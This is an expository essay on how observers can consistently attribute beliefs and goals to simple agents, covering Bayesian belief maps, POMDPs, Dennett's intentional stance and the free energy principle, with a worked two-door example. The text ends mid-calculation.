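# Which beliefs and goals can be attributed to an agent solving a task, and how they relate

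## The agent, its task and the observer

To attribute beliefs and goals to a system is to describe it as taking certain things to be true of its surroundings and wanting certain things from them, usually to explain or predict what it does. People routinely do this with each other and with animals, and they also do it with machines, as when someone says that the thermostat thinks the room is cold. Philosophers of mind have argued for decades about what such statements mean. Over roughly the past ten years, a small group of researchers, mostly in artificial life and cognitive science, has formulated part of this question mathematically, asking which beliefs and goals an observer can assign to a system without contradiction, given a full account of what it does.

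The *agent* is the system being described. It takes sensor values as inputs and produces actions as outputs, and the word does not imply that it has a mind. The *observer* is whoever draws the agent's boundary and attributes beliefs and goals to the agent. Observers can choose different boundaries. One may count the boiler as part of the thermostat, while another counts it as part of the house that the thermostat acts on, and the two will then list different actions and perhaps different goals.

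### How an agent and its environment interact

At each time step, the agent acts, the environment changes in response and returns a sensor value, and the agent's internal state then changes. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) model this loop as two machines that share a set A of actions and a set S of sensor values. A "machine" here is anything that changes in discrete steps, including living things.

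The agent is a *Moore machine*. It has a set X of internal states, a readout function r: X → A, which gives the action for each state, and an update function u: X × S → X, which gives the next state from the present state and the incoming sensor value. The environment is a *Mealy machine*, with a set Y of states and a single function e: Y × A → Y × S. That function takes the environment's state and the agent's action, and returns the environment's next state together with a sensor value. One step of the coupled pair, starting from (x, y), then goes as follows:

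a = r(x), (y′, s) = e(y, a), x′ = u(x, s).

The next step starts from the pair (x′, y′), so the two machines together need no outside input. They differ only in a convention about the order of events. Virgo and colleagues point out that nothing about a Moore machine is inherently agent-like.

A crude thermostat has two internal states, "cold" and "warm", which record its last reading. Its readout turns the heater on in the state "cold" and off in the state "warm". Suppose the room gains a degree when the heater is on and loses one when it is off, and the sensor reads "cold" below 20 degrees and "warm" otherwise. If the thermostat starts in "cold" with the room at 19, the heater goes on and the room reaches 20. The sensor then reads "warm" and the internal state changes to "warm". On the next step the heater goes off and the room falls back to 19. The thermostat and the room repeat this cycle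 forever.

Many tasks involve chance. The function e then returns a probability for each combination of next state and sensor value, and the readout of an agent that randomises returns a probability for each action.

The *history* at any moment is the list of actions and sensor values so far. A *policy* is the rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probabilities of its next actions, after each possible history. A policy describes only the agent's outward behaviour, so machines with quite different internal states can follow the same one. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) assume that observers know the whole policy, so they know what the agent would do under every sequence of inputs, not just what it did in one run. No experimenter has that much information, but the assumption is useful because it separates questions that behaviour can't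 settle even in principle from those left open by a shortage of data.

The *true environment* (Y, e) is the system the agent is actually coupled to. The *attributed model* (Z, f) is the environment that the observer describes the agent as believing it is in. It has its own states Z and its own function f, and shares only the actions and sensor values with the true environment. The two may be the same, but they can differ, because an observer may want to describe an agent that is outside its usual surroundings or wrong about how they work. If someone holds a lamp next to the thermostat's sensor, the true environment contains a lamp, but the observer can still describe the thermostat as believing that it is in an ordinary room.

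### Two forms of belief

The attributed model describes how the agent thinks its surroundings work. A belief about the current state of those surroundings can take two forms, and an example from *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) illustrates both. Four cells in a row are numbered 1 to 4 from west to east, and cell 3 is the goal. The agent can perceive only whether it is in the goal cell. At the start, it might be in cell 1, 2 or 4.

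A *possibilistic belief* is the set B of states that the agent holds possible, without any probabilities. After an action a and a sensor value s, Virgo and colleagues update it to

update(B, a, s) = { z′ : f(z, a) = (z′, s) for some z in B }.

The updated belief contains every state that the action can lead to from a state the agent held possible, provided that state agrees with the sensor reading. Suppose moves never fail, and an agent that moves into a wall stays where it is. The belief begins as {1, 2, 4}. The agent moves east and does not perceive the goal. The move leads from cell 1 to cell 2 and leaves an agent in cell 4 where it is. From cell 2 it would have led to the goal, so the belief becomes {2, 4}. After another move east without perceiving the goal, the belief is {4}, and the agent knows it is in cell 4.

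In the example as Kaelbling and colleagues give it, moves do fail. A move goes the intended way with probability 0.9 and the opposite way with probability 0.1. The set-valued belief then stays at {1, 2, 4} however often the agent moves east without reaching the goal, because each of those cells always remains possible. Some have become much more likely than others, though, and a *probabilistic belief* b, which gives each state z a probability b(z), keeps track of that. Its update follows Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each state by the probability of the new evidence in that state and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

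b′(z′) = O(s | z′, a) · Σ_z T(z′ | z, a) b(z) / P(s | a, b).

Here T(z′ | z, a) is the probability that action a leads from z to z′, and O(s | z′, a) is the probability of sensor value s when action a leads to z′. Dividing by the denominator, which is the overall probability of the sensor value, rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

Suppose the agent is equally likely to start in cell 1, 2 or 4. After it moves east, but before it perceives anything, the probabilities of the four cells are 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. The sensor then shows that the agent is not in the goal, cell 3, so that cell's probability becomes 0. Dividing the other three by their sum, 0.667, gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If the agent moves east again and still isn't in the goal, the probabilities become 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The agent is now probably in cell 4, though it will never be entirely sure of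 that.

### Three forms of goal

The literature is less uniform about goals. Virgo and colleagues use a *good set*, a set G of joint states (x, y) of agent and environment in which the task counts as being done. Because G includes both states, it can describe the task of a thermostat that should keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees or of an organism that should keep its own temperature within limits. The thermostat above, cycling between 19 and 20, never leaves its good set. The observer sets the limits of G, and measuring the room or the thermostat would not reveal them. This observer may be an engineer with a specification or a biologist with a hypothesis about what evolution favoured.

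McGregor and colleagues use a *success event* instead. At each step, the attributed model emits a sensor value and a mark of success or no success. The goal is to maximize the probability that success occurs at least once. The agent does not receive the mark, so it may keep trying after it has succeeded.

Decision theory and machine learning mostly use a *reward*, a number R(z, a) for taking action a in state z. The usual goal is to maximise the expected value of the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward on step t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. Kaelbling and colleagues note that one can also read γ as the probability that the run continues at each step. A reward can include penalties for delay or effort that are traded off against the value of the outcome, whereas a good set only separates acceptable states from unacceptable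 ones.

A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, combines an environment with a reward. It consists of a set of hidden states Z, a set of actions A, a set of sensor values S, the transition probabilities T, the observation probabilities O and the reward function R, together with a discount factor and a starting belief. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. T and O are the probabilistic form of the attributed model, and R is the goal. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected total reward. Such a policy needs no information about the past beyond the current probabilistic belief, because a correctly computed belief contains all the information in the history about the present state.

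To design behaviour, Kaelbling and colleagues assumed a reward and a complete and correct model of the world, and computed what the agent should do. An observer who attributes beliefs and goals starts from the behaviour and has to infer the model and the reward.

### Dennett's stances and the "as-if" programme

The idea that such an observer is taking an optional point of view comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagined someone trying to predict the moves of a chess computer. From the *physical stance*, they would use the laws of nature to trace the effects of each input through the circuits, which would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. From the *design stance*, they would follow the program's instructions and assume that every part works as designed. Dennett thought the best chess programs were already too complicated in 1971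 for even their own designers to do this. That leaves the *intentional stance*, from which they would assume that the machine has certain information about the board and the goal of winning, and predict that it will make the most rational move given both.

Predicting a system's behaviour from its design takes less work than predicting it from physics, and predicting it from beliefs and goals takes less still, but each step adds a way for the prediction to be wrong. A design-stance prediction fails when something breaks. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the example of an alarm clock. Anyone can predict from the outside when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but that prediction is unreliable if the clock has been filled with liquid helium. An intentional prediction also fails when something breaks, and it fails when the machine works as designed but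 the design is poor.

The same essay describes how to take the intentional stance. An observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act on its beliefs to get what it wants. As a first rule for beliefs, Dennett proposed attributing every truth that is relevant to the system's interests and that its experience has made available. False beliefs then need a special explanation, such as an illusion or a lie.

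Which beliefs an observer attributes to an agent depends on which desires the observer attributes to it, and vice versa. Dennett described a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another. An observer who assumes that the mouse has noticed both, and that it wants food and safety, predicts that it will go to the cheese. If it goes to the cat instead, it may not have seen the cat, or it may have seen the cat and not been afraid, and its movement alone does not show which. Dennett held in 1971 that ascriptions of belief and desire "must be interdependent", and that the only fixed points are the creature's needs for survival, the regularities in its behaviour and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well. The formal work accepts this interdependence but mostly does not appeal to natural selection, so it has fewer fixed points.

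Dennett also remarked in 1971 that calling something an intentional system means only that one can predict it by ascribing beliefs to it, not that it really has them. Research on *as-if agency*, including the work of McGregor and of Virgo, takes the same approach. Researchers compare what a system does with what a formal theory of rationality would recommend. If the two roughly match for some choice of beliefs and goals, the system behaves as if it were an agent with those beliefs and goals. This leaves open whether it really is one, which is useful because scholars have never agreed on whether simple systems are agents. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig count simple feedback systems as agents in their standard artificial-intelligence textbook, whereas the philosophers Hans Jonas and Fred Dretske denied that they are. Both sides can accept a theorem about how a thermostat behaves. Researchers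 on as-if agency also expect that more than one attribution may fit the same system.

### Why a goal alone does not explain mistakes

A working thermostat's goal seems enough to explain what it does, so an observer might wonder whether attributing beliefs to it adds anything. McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, argue that beliefs become necessary to the explanation once a system makes mistakes. They support this with a thought experiment about a scientist who understands physics but has no notion of minds.

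A scientist studies a small blob on a laboratory floor. In each trial a ball rolls down a rugged slope and, within five seconds, drops from one of two chutes 10 cm apart. In over 90% of trials the blob is directly under the correct chute within those five seconds, and it never exceeds a certain top speed. The scientist wants to predict which half of the floor the blob will be on after three seconds, and she can do so by reasoning back from where it should end up. Suppose its top speed is 2 cm per second. With two seconds left, the blob must be within 4 cm of its final position. The line dividing the floor is 5 cm from each chute, so the blob must already be on the correct side. McGregor and Chrisley call this *temporal interpolation*. The expected end serves as a goal, but the prediction doesn't yet involve anything that serves as a belief.

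She could in principle reason forward from how the ball was released. But the slope is so irregular that there is no visible pattern in which releases send the ball left, so she would have to list them. The description "the blob ends up where the ball does" is far shorter than that list.

In the revised experiment, the ball starts in a way that normally leads to chute 1. A door then closes the lead-lined box around the slope, and a magnetic field inside the box diverts the ball to chute 2. An observer who reasons from the goal alone expects the blob to do whatever will actually put it under the ball, and so predicts chute 2. But the blob's movement depends only on its own state and on what reaches it from outside. The field changes neither, so the blob should go to chute 1, as it would without the magnet. To predict this, the scientist has to ask what behaviour would bring the blob under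 the ball in a world that differs from the real one, and this other world serves as the blob's false belief. The scientist now expects the agent to do what would achieve its goals if its beliefs were true, rather than what would actually achieve them.

Psychologists test children for the same step. A doll called Sally puts a marble in a box and leaves, and a doll called Anne moves it to another box. When asked where Sally will look when she returns, young children tend to point to where the marble is now. Reasoning from Sally's goal alone gives the same answer.

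McGregor and Chrisley present the argument as heuristic, and claim only that their conditions are sufficient for explanations of this kind, not that they are necessary. The argument relies on a demanding assumption, that the observer knows what can and cannot causally affect the system. The content of the false belief is the most typical state of affairs compatible with what the blob has sensed, so it also depends on which trials the observer treats as typical. Still, the central step seems sound. To explain both a system's successes and its errors in one account, an observer needs a description of the world that can differ from the actual world, which is why the attributed model (Z, f) has its own symbols.

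### The two-door device

A very simple device is enough to put these definitions to work. Food lies behind one of two doors, left or right, with equal probability. The device can listen, open the left door or open the right door. Each time it listens, a signal names one of the doors, and it names the correct one with probability q, independently of earlier signals. For the signals to be of any use as they stand, q must be above one half. The device counts the "left" signals minus the "right" signals, starting from 0, and follows these rules:

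| Count | Action | Next count after "left" | Next count after "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | open the right door, then stop | – | – |
| −1 | listen | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | listen | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | listen | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | open the left door, then stop | – | – |

The signals left, right, left, left take the count through 1, 0, 1 and 2, and the device opens the left door. It never opens a door before receiving two signals, and it has no fixed limit on how long it may listen. As a Moore machine, its six internal states are the five counts and a final state in which it has stopped. The column of actions gives its readout, and the last two columns give its update. The hidden state of its true environment is the position of the food, which listening does not change.

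The device resembles the "tiger problem" that Kaelbling and colleagues used to illustrate POMDPs, in which one door hides a tiger and the other a reward. Listening has a reward of −1, opening the correct door +10, and opening the tiger's door −100. Each signal is right with probability 0.85. In the long run, the best policy for an agent that begins with no idea where the tiger is uses the same count. The agent listens until one side leads by two, then opens the door on the other side. But after a door is opened, the tiger problem starts again with the tiger behind a random door, whereas the device stops for good. The result for the tiger problem therefore doesn't prove that counting to two is optimal for the device.

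A second device could store the full list of signals and recompute the difference each time. It would follow the same policy but use far more internal states, and an observer who saw only signals and actions could not tell the two devices apart. Neither device has an internal state that stands for q, food or the even odds at the start. Those are facts about the environment, and the observer decides whether to include them in a description of what the device believes.

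## Attributing beliefs to a system's internal states

The two-door device contains a count and a rule for changing it. To say that the device thinks the food is probably on the left, an observer has to decide which belief each count represents. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) gives the conditions for doing this without contradiction. Roughly, when evidence changes the internal state, the belief assigned to it must change as a correct reasoner's would.

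Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ask whether the changes in a system's internal states are consistent with the proposed beliefs. They assume that the observer already knows how those states change, and admit that this is a strong assumption. Dennett's test was instead whether attributing beliefs helps to predict what a system does.

### What the observer supplies

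The internal states X, the sensor values S and the update function u belong to the system, and an experimenter could in principle measure how the states change. The observer supplies everything else, including a set Z of hidden states that the beliefs are about. For the two-door device, Z might be the two possible positions of the food. The observer also supplies the attributed model, written f(z′, s | z, a), which is the probability that the environment moves from z to z′ and returns the sensor value s when the agent takes action a. The observer's *belief map* ψ assigns each internal state x a probability distribution over Z, and ψ(z | x) is the probability that this distribution gives to the hidden state z.

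The observer uses the map ψ to assign meanings to the system's internal states, but nothing inside the system computes ψ. In their later work on good regulators, Virgo and colleagues stress that the observer chooses the map, but that the patterns in the system's behaviour that make a map possible are real properties of the system.

The 2021 definition covered systems that only receive inputs. Biehl and Virgo added actions. Under their definition, even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which it believes that it influences its surroundings, although its "actions" exist only in that interpretation.

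### The consistency condition

Suppose the agent is in the internal state x. It takes the action r(x), receives the sensor value s and moves to x′ = u(x, s). The observer now has two ways to find its new belief. One is to take the old belief, ψ(· | x), and update it by Bayes' rule. The other is to look up what the belief map assigns to x′. The map is *consistent* if both give the same answer for every internal state and every sensor value that the old belief allows:

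ψ(z′ | x′) = Σ_z f(z′, s | z, r(x)) ψ(z | x) / P(s | x).

Here P(s | x) is the numerator summed over all z′. If the update is partly random, the equation must hold for every x′ the system might move to.

The condition concerns single steps, but Virgo and colleagues proved that it extends to whole input sequences when the machine updates deterministically. If such a machine satisfies the condition, then after any sequence of inputs that the belief allows, the map assigns exactly the belief that a Bayesian would reach from the starting belief and the whole sequence.

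### Many belief maps for one device

For the two-door device, let the attributed model say that the food stays where it is and that each signal names the correct door with probability q. This q is now part of the description, and the true accuracy of the signals may be different. At count n, the belief map assigns

ψ(left | n) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q)ⁿ).

The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds. At count n, the odds that the food is on the left are (q/(1 − q))ⁿ to 1. By Bayes' rule, a "left" signal multiplies the odds by q/(1 − q), and it raises the count by one. A "right" signal divides the odds by the same number and lowers the count by one, so the count and the odds always change together.

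If q = 0.85, a device at count 1 has a belief of 0.85 in "left". Suppose it then receives the signal "left". The probability that the food is on the left and the signal is "left" is 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. The probability that the food is on the right and the signal is "left" is 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. Bayes' rule gives 0.7225/(0.7225 + 0.0225) = 0.970, which is also the formula's value at count 2.

This argument does not require q to be 0.85. The table gives the belief that the food is on the left for three values of q.

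| Count | q = 0.85 | q = 0.70 | q = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.030 | 0.155 | 0.970 |
| −1 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 0.845 | 0.030 |

All three maps are consistent with the same machine. Under the map in the last column, the device believes the signals are usually wrong, and at count 2 it is almost sure that the food is on the right. It then opens the left door, which seems absurd only if we assume the device wants the food, and the consistency condition does not involve goals. The device does not have to start at even odds either. An observer could set q = 0.70 and give the device a belief of 0.70 at count 0 that the food is on the left. Its beliefs at counts −2 to 2 would then be 0.30, 0.50, 0.70, 0.845 and 0.927.

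Virgo and colleagues give a similar example, a counter that runs over all the whole numbers with q = 0.75, so that the beliefs at 0, 1 and 2 are 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90. (The formula printed in their appendix has a slip. Its two probabilities sum to one half, and the exponents are the wrong way round.)

The dynamics rule out some beliefs. The device can enter its stopped state from count 2 or count −2. Suppose q is 0.85 and opening a door gives the device no new information. If the map assigned the stopped state a belief about the food, that belief would have to put probability 0.970 on the left door to fit one route and 0.030 to fit the other. An observer can avoid this contradiction by adding a hidden state, "over", which the environment enters as soon as a door opens. The observer can then assign the stopped state the belief that the trial is over, and no belief about where the food was.

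The thermostat, whose two internal states record its last reading, shows the same kind of restriction. Suppose an observer describes it as believing that the room is permanently cold or permanently warm, and that each reading is right with probability 0.85. Starting from even odds, one "cold" reading should raise the belief that the room is cold to 0.85, and a second should raise it to 0.970, but the thermostat is in the same internal state after each reading. The only consistent maps for this model give both internal states the same certainty, which no reading can change. If the observer's model instead has the room become cold or warm at random at each step, with equal probability, then earlier readings give no information about its current state, and 0.85 is the right belief after every "cold" reading. An observer can therefore consistently attribute uncertain beliefs to a machine that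 doesn't store earlier readings, provided the observer's model makes those readings irrelevant.

### False beliefs and inputs that should not happen

The consistency condition does not refer to the true environment, so a device can reason consistently from a wrong model. Suppose the signals are actually right only 60% of the time. When the count reaches 2, the food is on the left with probability 0.69, but an observer who has chosen q = 0.85 will describe the device as 97% sure, so its beliefs are consistent but badly overconfident.

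Virgo and colleagues point out that the attributed model can differ from the real world in its causal structure as well as its numerical values. In the two-door model, the food stays put and the signals are independent given its position. In reality, the food might move between signals, or each signal might copy the last. The device would still update in the same way, and an observer could describe it as unable to perceive the connections among its inputs.

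Virgo and colleagues call a sensor value *subjectively impossible* if it has probability zero under the agent's current belief. Such an input may still occur. Bayes' rule would then require dividing by zero, so it gives no posterior, and the consistency condition allows any next belief. Virgo and colleagues compare this with logic, where any statement follows from a contradiction. In their example, a machine has three internal states, one for being unsure between two hypotheses and one for being certain of each. Each input reveals which hypothesis is true. If the machine is certain of one hypothesis and receives the input that belongs to the other, it can jump at random and its belief map remains consistent.

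The two-door device has an interpretation of this sort, with q = 1. It becomes certain after a single signal. If a contrary signal follows, the count returns to 0 and its belief returns to even odds. The definition permits this response to an impossible input, though it is not one we would want from a reasoner. Virgo and colleagues mention two possible remedies but do not develop them. The map could leave some internal states without a belief, or the definition could include conditions on what happens after an impossible input.

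### Several states with one belief, and one state with several

A belief map may assign the same belief to many internal states. The second device described earlier stores the full list of signals instead of the difference. An observer can assign each list the belief that belongs to its difference, and the map is consistent because the differences change exactly as before. Biehl and Virgo describe this as a coarse-graining that comes with the interpretation. The map ignores details of the state that don't affect the belief, so it can apply to a system with far more physical states than beliefs.

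The extra detail can also support beliefs that the simpler device could not have. Virgo and colleagues consider a machine that keeps separate totals of two kinds of input. Every interpretation of the difference counter also applies to this machine, but it can also be interpreted as estimating an unknown proportion, such as the bias of a coin. If i and j are the two totals, each starting at 1, the belief about the proportion h of "left" signals is a curve with height proportional to hⁱ⁻¹(1 − h)ʲ⁻¹. Statisticians call this family of curves a *conjugate prior*, and use it because updating the belief only requires adding 1 to a total.

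After the signals left, right, left, left, the totals are 4 and 2, so the expected proportion is 4/6, or 0.67. After left, left, the totals are 3 and 1, so the expected proportion is 3/4, or 0.75. The totals differ by 2 in both cases, so the two-door device is in the same state and cannot hold these two different beliefs, whereas the machine with separate totals can. At any moment, an observer may describe that machine as believing something about the position of some food or about the bias of a coin, and both descriptions fit its dynamics perfectly.

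### Noise and approximation

For machines with finitely many states, inputs and hidden states, the consistency condition depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are. Virgo and colleagues use this to show that if every internal state can follow every other under every input, however rarely, the only consistent maps assign every internal state the same belief, so the machine never learns anything. This is because at any moment at least one input has positive probability according to the current belief, and Bayes' rule gives a single posterior for that input. Since the machine might move to any of its states, all of them must carry that posterior.

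Much less noise is enough to spoil the belief interpretation of the two-door device. Suppose the device misses one signal in a million, leaving the count unchanged. After a "left" at count 1, it may be at count 2 or still at count 1, so both counts must have the same posterior. The same argument applies at the other counts. If the attributed model allows both signals every time the device listens, all five counts end up with the same belief. An observer can keep the interpretation by moving the agent's boundary inward, so that the sensor value is whatever reaches the counter and a missed signal counts as "no signal". This is reasonable here because the fault is in the sensor, but it would be harder to justify if the counter itself sometimes made errors.

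Systems that reason approximately fail the definition for a related reason. Suppose a counter keeps listening but cannot go above 2 or below −2. With q = 0.85, a further "left" at count 2 should raise the belief from 0.970 to 0.995, but the internal state does not change. Most people would say that this counter has roughly the right beliefs, but the definition does not allow for approximation. Biehl and Virgo accept that approximate reasoners fall outside their scope, and say that exactness keeps the concepts simpler. Virgo and colleagues expect that someone could write similar conditions for approximate updating. Without such conditions, the theory strictly applies only to idealised machines, and it is hard to see how it could apply to an animal's brain except through a simplified description of it.

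### Controllers that mirror their surroundings

The *internal model principle* is a family of results in control theory that goes back to work by Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham in the 1970s. It holds, roughly, that a controller that cancels a class of disturbances must contain a model of whatever produces them. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) asked whether the principle is connected to beliefs in the Bayesian sense.

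Baltieri and colleagues set out the assumptions behind one abstract version of the principle. The system has three connected parts: an environment that produces disturbances and runs on its own, a *plant* (the thing to be controlled), and a controller that receives the plant's state. From any starting point, the whole system must eventually reach a set of target states and stay there. After that, the controller must also run on its own, without responding to the plant. The rationale is that the controller reacts to errors, and there are none once the system is on target. They call this a strong assumption and note that it fails for a controller that has to keep correcting for noise within a margin of error.

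Under these assumptions, the settled controller mirrors the whole system of environment, plant and controller. Each joint state of the system corresponds to one state of the controller, and this correspondence holds as both change over time. The traditional result, in which the controller mirrors the environment alone, also requires assuming that each state of the settled environment occurs with exactly one state of the whole system. Baltieri and colleagues find this assumption hard to motivate in practice.

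To turn the mirroring into beliefs, they assign each controller state the set of disturbance phases that can accompany it. Suppose a disturbance runs through four phases, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and pushes the plant up in the even phases and down in the odd ones. Once the controller has brought the plant on target, it needs just two alternating states, "push down" and "push up". An observer can assign "push down" the belief that the phase is 0 or 2, and "push up" the belief that it is 1 or 3. These beliefs are possibilistic, which means they are sets of possible phases without probabilities. When the controller changes state, the set changes too, as correct reasoning requires.

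The attributed model in this construction is a less detailed version of the real environment. In the environment, phase 0 leads to phase 1, but the controller has the same state in phases 1 and 3, so in the model phase 0 can lead to either. Baltieri and colleagues proved that the construction always gives a consistent belief map. Virgo and colleagues summarize the result as showing that "being a model" of something, in the sense of mirroring it, implies "having a model" of it, in the sense of holding beliefs about it.

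The beliefs it yields are limited in two ways. A settled controller ignores its observations and updates its beliefs on a schedule, like someone who tracks a train's position by the timetable without looking out of the window. Its possible beliefs also never overlap, since each state of the world belongs to exactly one of them. The two-door device, by contrast, changes its belief in response to what it hears. Baltieri and colleagues conclude that belief maps are the more general notion, and that the control theorists' notion of a model is too restrictive from a Bayesian point of view.

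### Bayes' rule from making a machine deterministic

So far, the theory has taken Bayes' rule as a standard from outside. *Bayesian updates from coalgebraic determinisation* (Baltieri and Virgo, 2026) derives the rule from a construction that computer scientists have used since 1959 to make nondeterministic machines deterministic. A nondeterministic machine may have several possible next states for the same input. The construction replaces it with a machine whose states are sets of the old machine's states. In the row of four cells, an agent that may be in cell 1, 2 or 4 and moves east may then be in cell 2, 3 or 4, so the set {1, 2, 4} has exactly one successor, {2, 3, 4}.

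Later work generalised this construction from sets to other kinds of uncertainty, including probabilities. The new machine's states are then probability distributions over the old machine's states, which look just like beliefs. But if the old machine is a random Moore machine, whose output depends only on its present state, the distributions do not change as beliefs should. In the two-door environment, for example, a distribution that starts at even odds stays at 0.50 and 0.50 however many signals arrive, because listening does not move the food. That correctly gives a one-half chance that the next signal is "left" for someone who has not heard the earlier signals, but it is no use to a device that has heard them.

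Baltieri and Virgo start from a Mealy machine, in which the output and the next state come out of a step together. With q = 0.85 and even odds, one step of listening has four possible results:

| | Food on the left | Food on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Signal "left" | 0.425 | 0.075 |
| Signal "right" | 0.075 | 0.425 |

The joint distribution factors into the probability of each signal and the probabilities of the hidden states given that signal. The signal "left" has probability 0.425 + 0.075 = 0.50, so by Bayes' rule, given that signal, the food is on the left with probability 0.425/0.50 = 0.85. Baltieri and Virgo prove that applying the general construction to Mealy machines with random behaviour always produces a machine whose states are beliefs, updated by Bayes' rule. With sets in place of probabilities, the construction gives the possibilistic update instead.

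Whether the new machine conditions on earlier outputs depends on what it has to predict. The Moore version tracks only the present output, while the Mealy version tracks whole sequences of outputs. After one "left", the probability of another is 0.745 rather than 0.50, so the Mealy version must condition on earlier outputs. An agent that chooses its actions based on earlier observations needs predictions like those of the Mealy version.

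The derivation also gives another way to understand the consistency condition, because it constructs an ideal "belief machine" for any attributed model. A consistent belief map matches each internal state of the agent to a state of that machine, and the two still match after they both receive an input, as long as the belief allows that input. The derivation shows that Bayes' rule follows once the observer has chosen a model and requires correct predictions from it, but it doesn't determine which model to choose.

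### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle* also treats internal states as standing for beliefs about the outside world, but it leaves the observer much less choice. It divides the world into external states, internal states and a *Markov blanket* between them, made up of the system's sensory and active states. Given the state of the blanket, the internal and external states are statistically independent. The principle holds that one can interpret the internal states as carrying out approximate Bayesian inference about the external ones.

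Virgo and colleagues tried to identify the belief map in this theory. The theory assumes that the agent and its environment together have settled into stable long-run statistics. For each state of the blanket, those statistics give an average internal state and an average external state. A *synchronisation map* links the average internal state to the average external state, provided that each average internal state goes with only one average external state. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) describes the map as associating internal states with the most likely external causes, given the sensory information. In the version that Virgo and colleagues examine, the belief is a bell curve centred on the external state that the map gives.

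The attributed belief therefore depends on the actual environment. If the two-door device's signals are really right 60% of the time, an observer who bases the model on the environment's real statistics has to assign count 2 a belief of 0.69. The device could still be wrong on a particular trial, but nobody could describe it as overconfident about its signals. In return, the observer no longer has to choose among many values of q, and the theory covers approximate reasoning, which the exact condition excludes. Virgo and colleagues did not know whether the free energy principle could be restated as a consistency condition of its own. They suggest that its underlying idea may be that the best model is the one closest to the true environment.

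The contrast is not absolute. Biehl and Virgo report that Thomas Parr, who has written on the principle with Friston, discussed in 2022 a version in which the model can differ from the environment. Researchers also disagree about whether the synchronisation holds at all. *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) lists several works in which researchers argue that minimising free energy makes internal states mirror external ones, and several in which others argue or demonstrate that it need not.

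*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) explains that a Markov blanket is necessary but not sufficient for the inferential reading, and recounts a further objection known as the "Markov blanket trick". Critics argue that if a researcher may draw the blanket after the fact, any dynamics can be redescribed as inference, which makes the inferential reading hard to falsify. If they are right, an observer who applies the free energy principle still chooses which beliefs to attribute, by choosing where to draw the blanket.

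## Adding goals, and how beliefs and goals trade off

A consistent belief map does not explain why an agent acts as it does, so the observer also has to attribute a goal. If the two-door device opens the left door while almost sure that the food is on the right, whether that is foolish depends on its goal.

### Interpreting a system as solving a POMDP

Biehl and Virgo define goals by means of the POMDP, the decision problem with a hidden state, noisy observations and rewards. The observer supplies both a belief map ψ and a POMDP. The system has a consistent interpretation as solving that POMDP if it meets two conditions. The belief map must satisfy the consistency condition, and in every internal state x the system must take an action that is optimal for the belief assigned to x:

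r(x) = π*(ψ(· | x)).

Here r is the readout and π* is an optimal policy, written as a function from beliefs to actions.

To find π*, one first works out how much each belief is worth. Let V*(b) be the highest expected total reward that any policy can achieve from belief b. It satisfies the *Bellman equation*:

V*(b) = max_a [ Σ_z b(z) R(z, a) + γ Σ_s P(s | a, b) V*(b′) ].

The first sum is the immediate reward the agent expects from action a. The second covers everything later. For each sensor value s that might follow, it multiplies the value of the updated belief b′ by the probability of s. The optimal action maximizes the total in brackets. Because V* appears on both sides, the usual way to solve the equation is to start from a guess and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the values settle. The second sum also explains why an agent might give up immediate reward for information.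 Listening earns the device no immediate reward, but it can lead to beliefs from which the device chooses better.

Biehl and Virgo point out that the standard solution of a POMDP already fits their definition, since its internal states are beliefs, it updates them by Bayes' rule, and its output is π*. The definition also covers machines whose internal states only represent beliefs, as the device's counts do. They work through one example in full, based on a solution that Edward Sondik published in 1978. The machine's internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which the observer interprets as the probability of the first of two hidden states. The machine switches from one action to the other when this number crosses 0.1188.

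They propose calling the pair of a machine and a POMDP an "agent", so one machine can be part of many agents. The machine never observes the reward R, and nothing inside the machine has to correspond to R. A reward that is the same for every state and action makes every policy optimal, so the definition allows empty goals.

The system's actions also need to be optimal only under the attributed model, which may be wrong. Suppose an observer describes the device as believing that 85% of signals are right and as treating a wrong door as 20 times as bad as having to wait for one more signal. Waiting for a lead of two is then optimal, as the calculation below shows. If only 60% of signals are really right, the device would do better to open a door after the first signal, but the interpretation is still consistent.

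### What the two-door device could want

Suppose the observer says that the device wants to open the door with the food and to listen as little as possible. Let each signal reduce the reward by 1, and let D be the reward for opening the right door minus the reward for opening the wrong one. Only this difference matters, because the device always opens a door in the end. Biehl and Virgo's definition discounts rewards, but the figures here don't, which makes little difference if the discount factor γ is close to 1.

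The two doors are alike and the belief depends only on the count, so the best policy is to listen until one side leads by some number k. If each signal is right with probability q, the device then opens the wrong door with probability

ε = (1 − q)ᵏ / (qᵏ + (1 − q)ᵏ).

This is the doubt that remains at count k. The average number of signals is

N = k(1 − 2ε) / (2q − 1).

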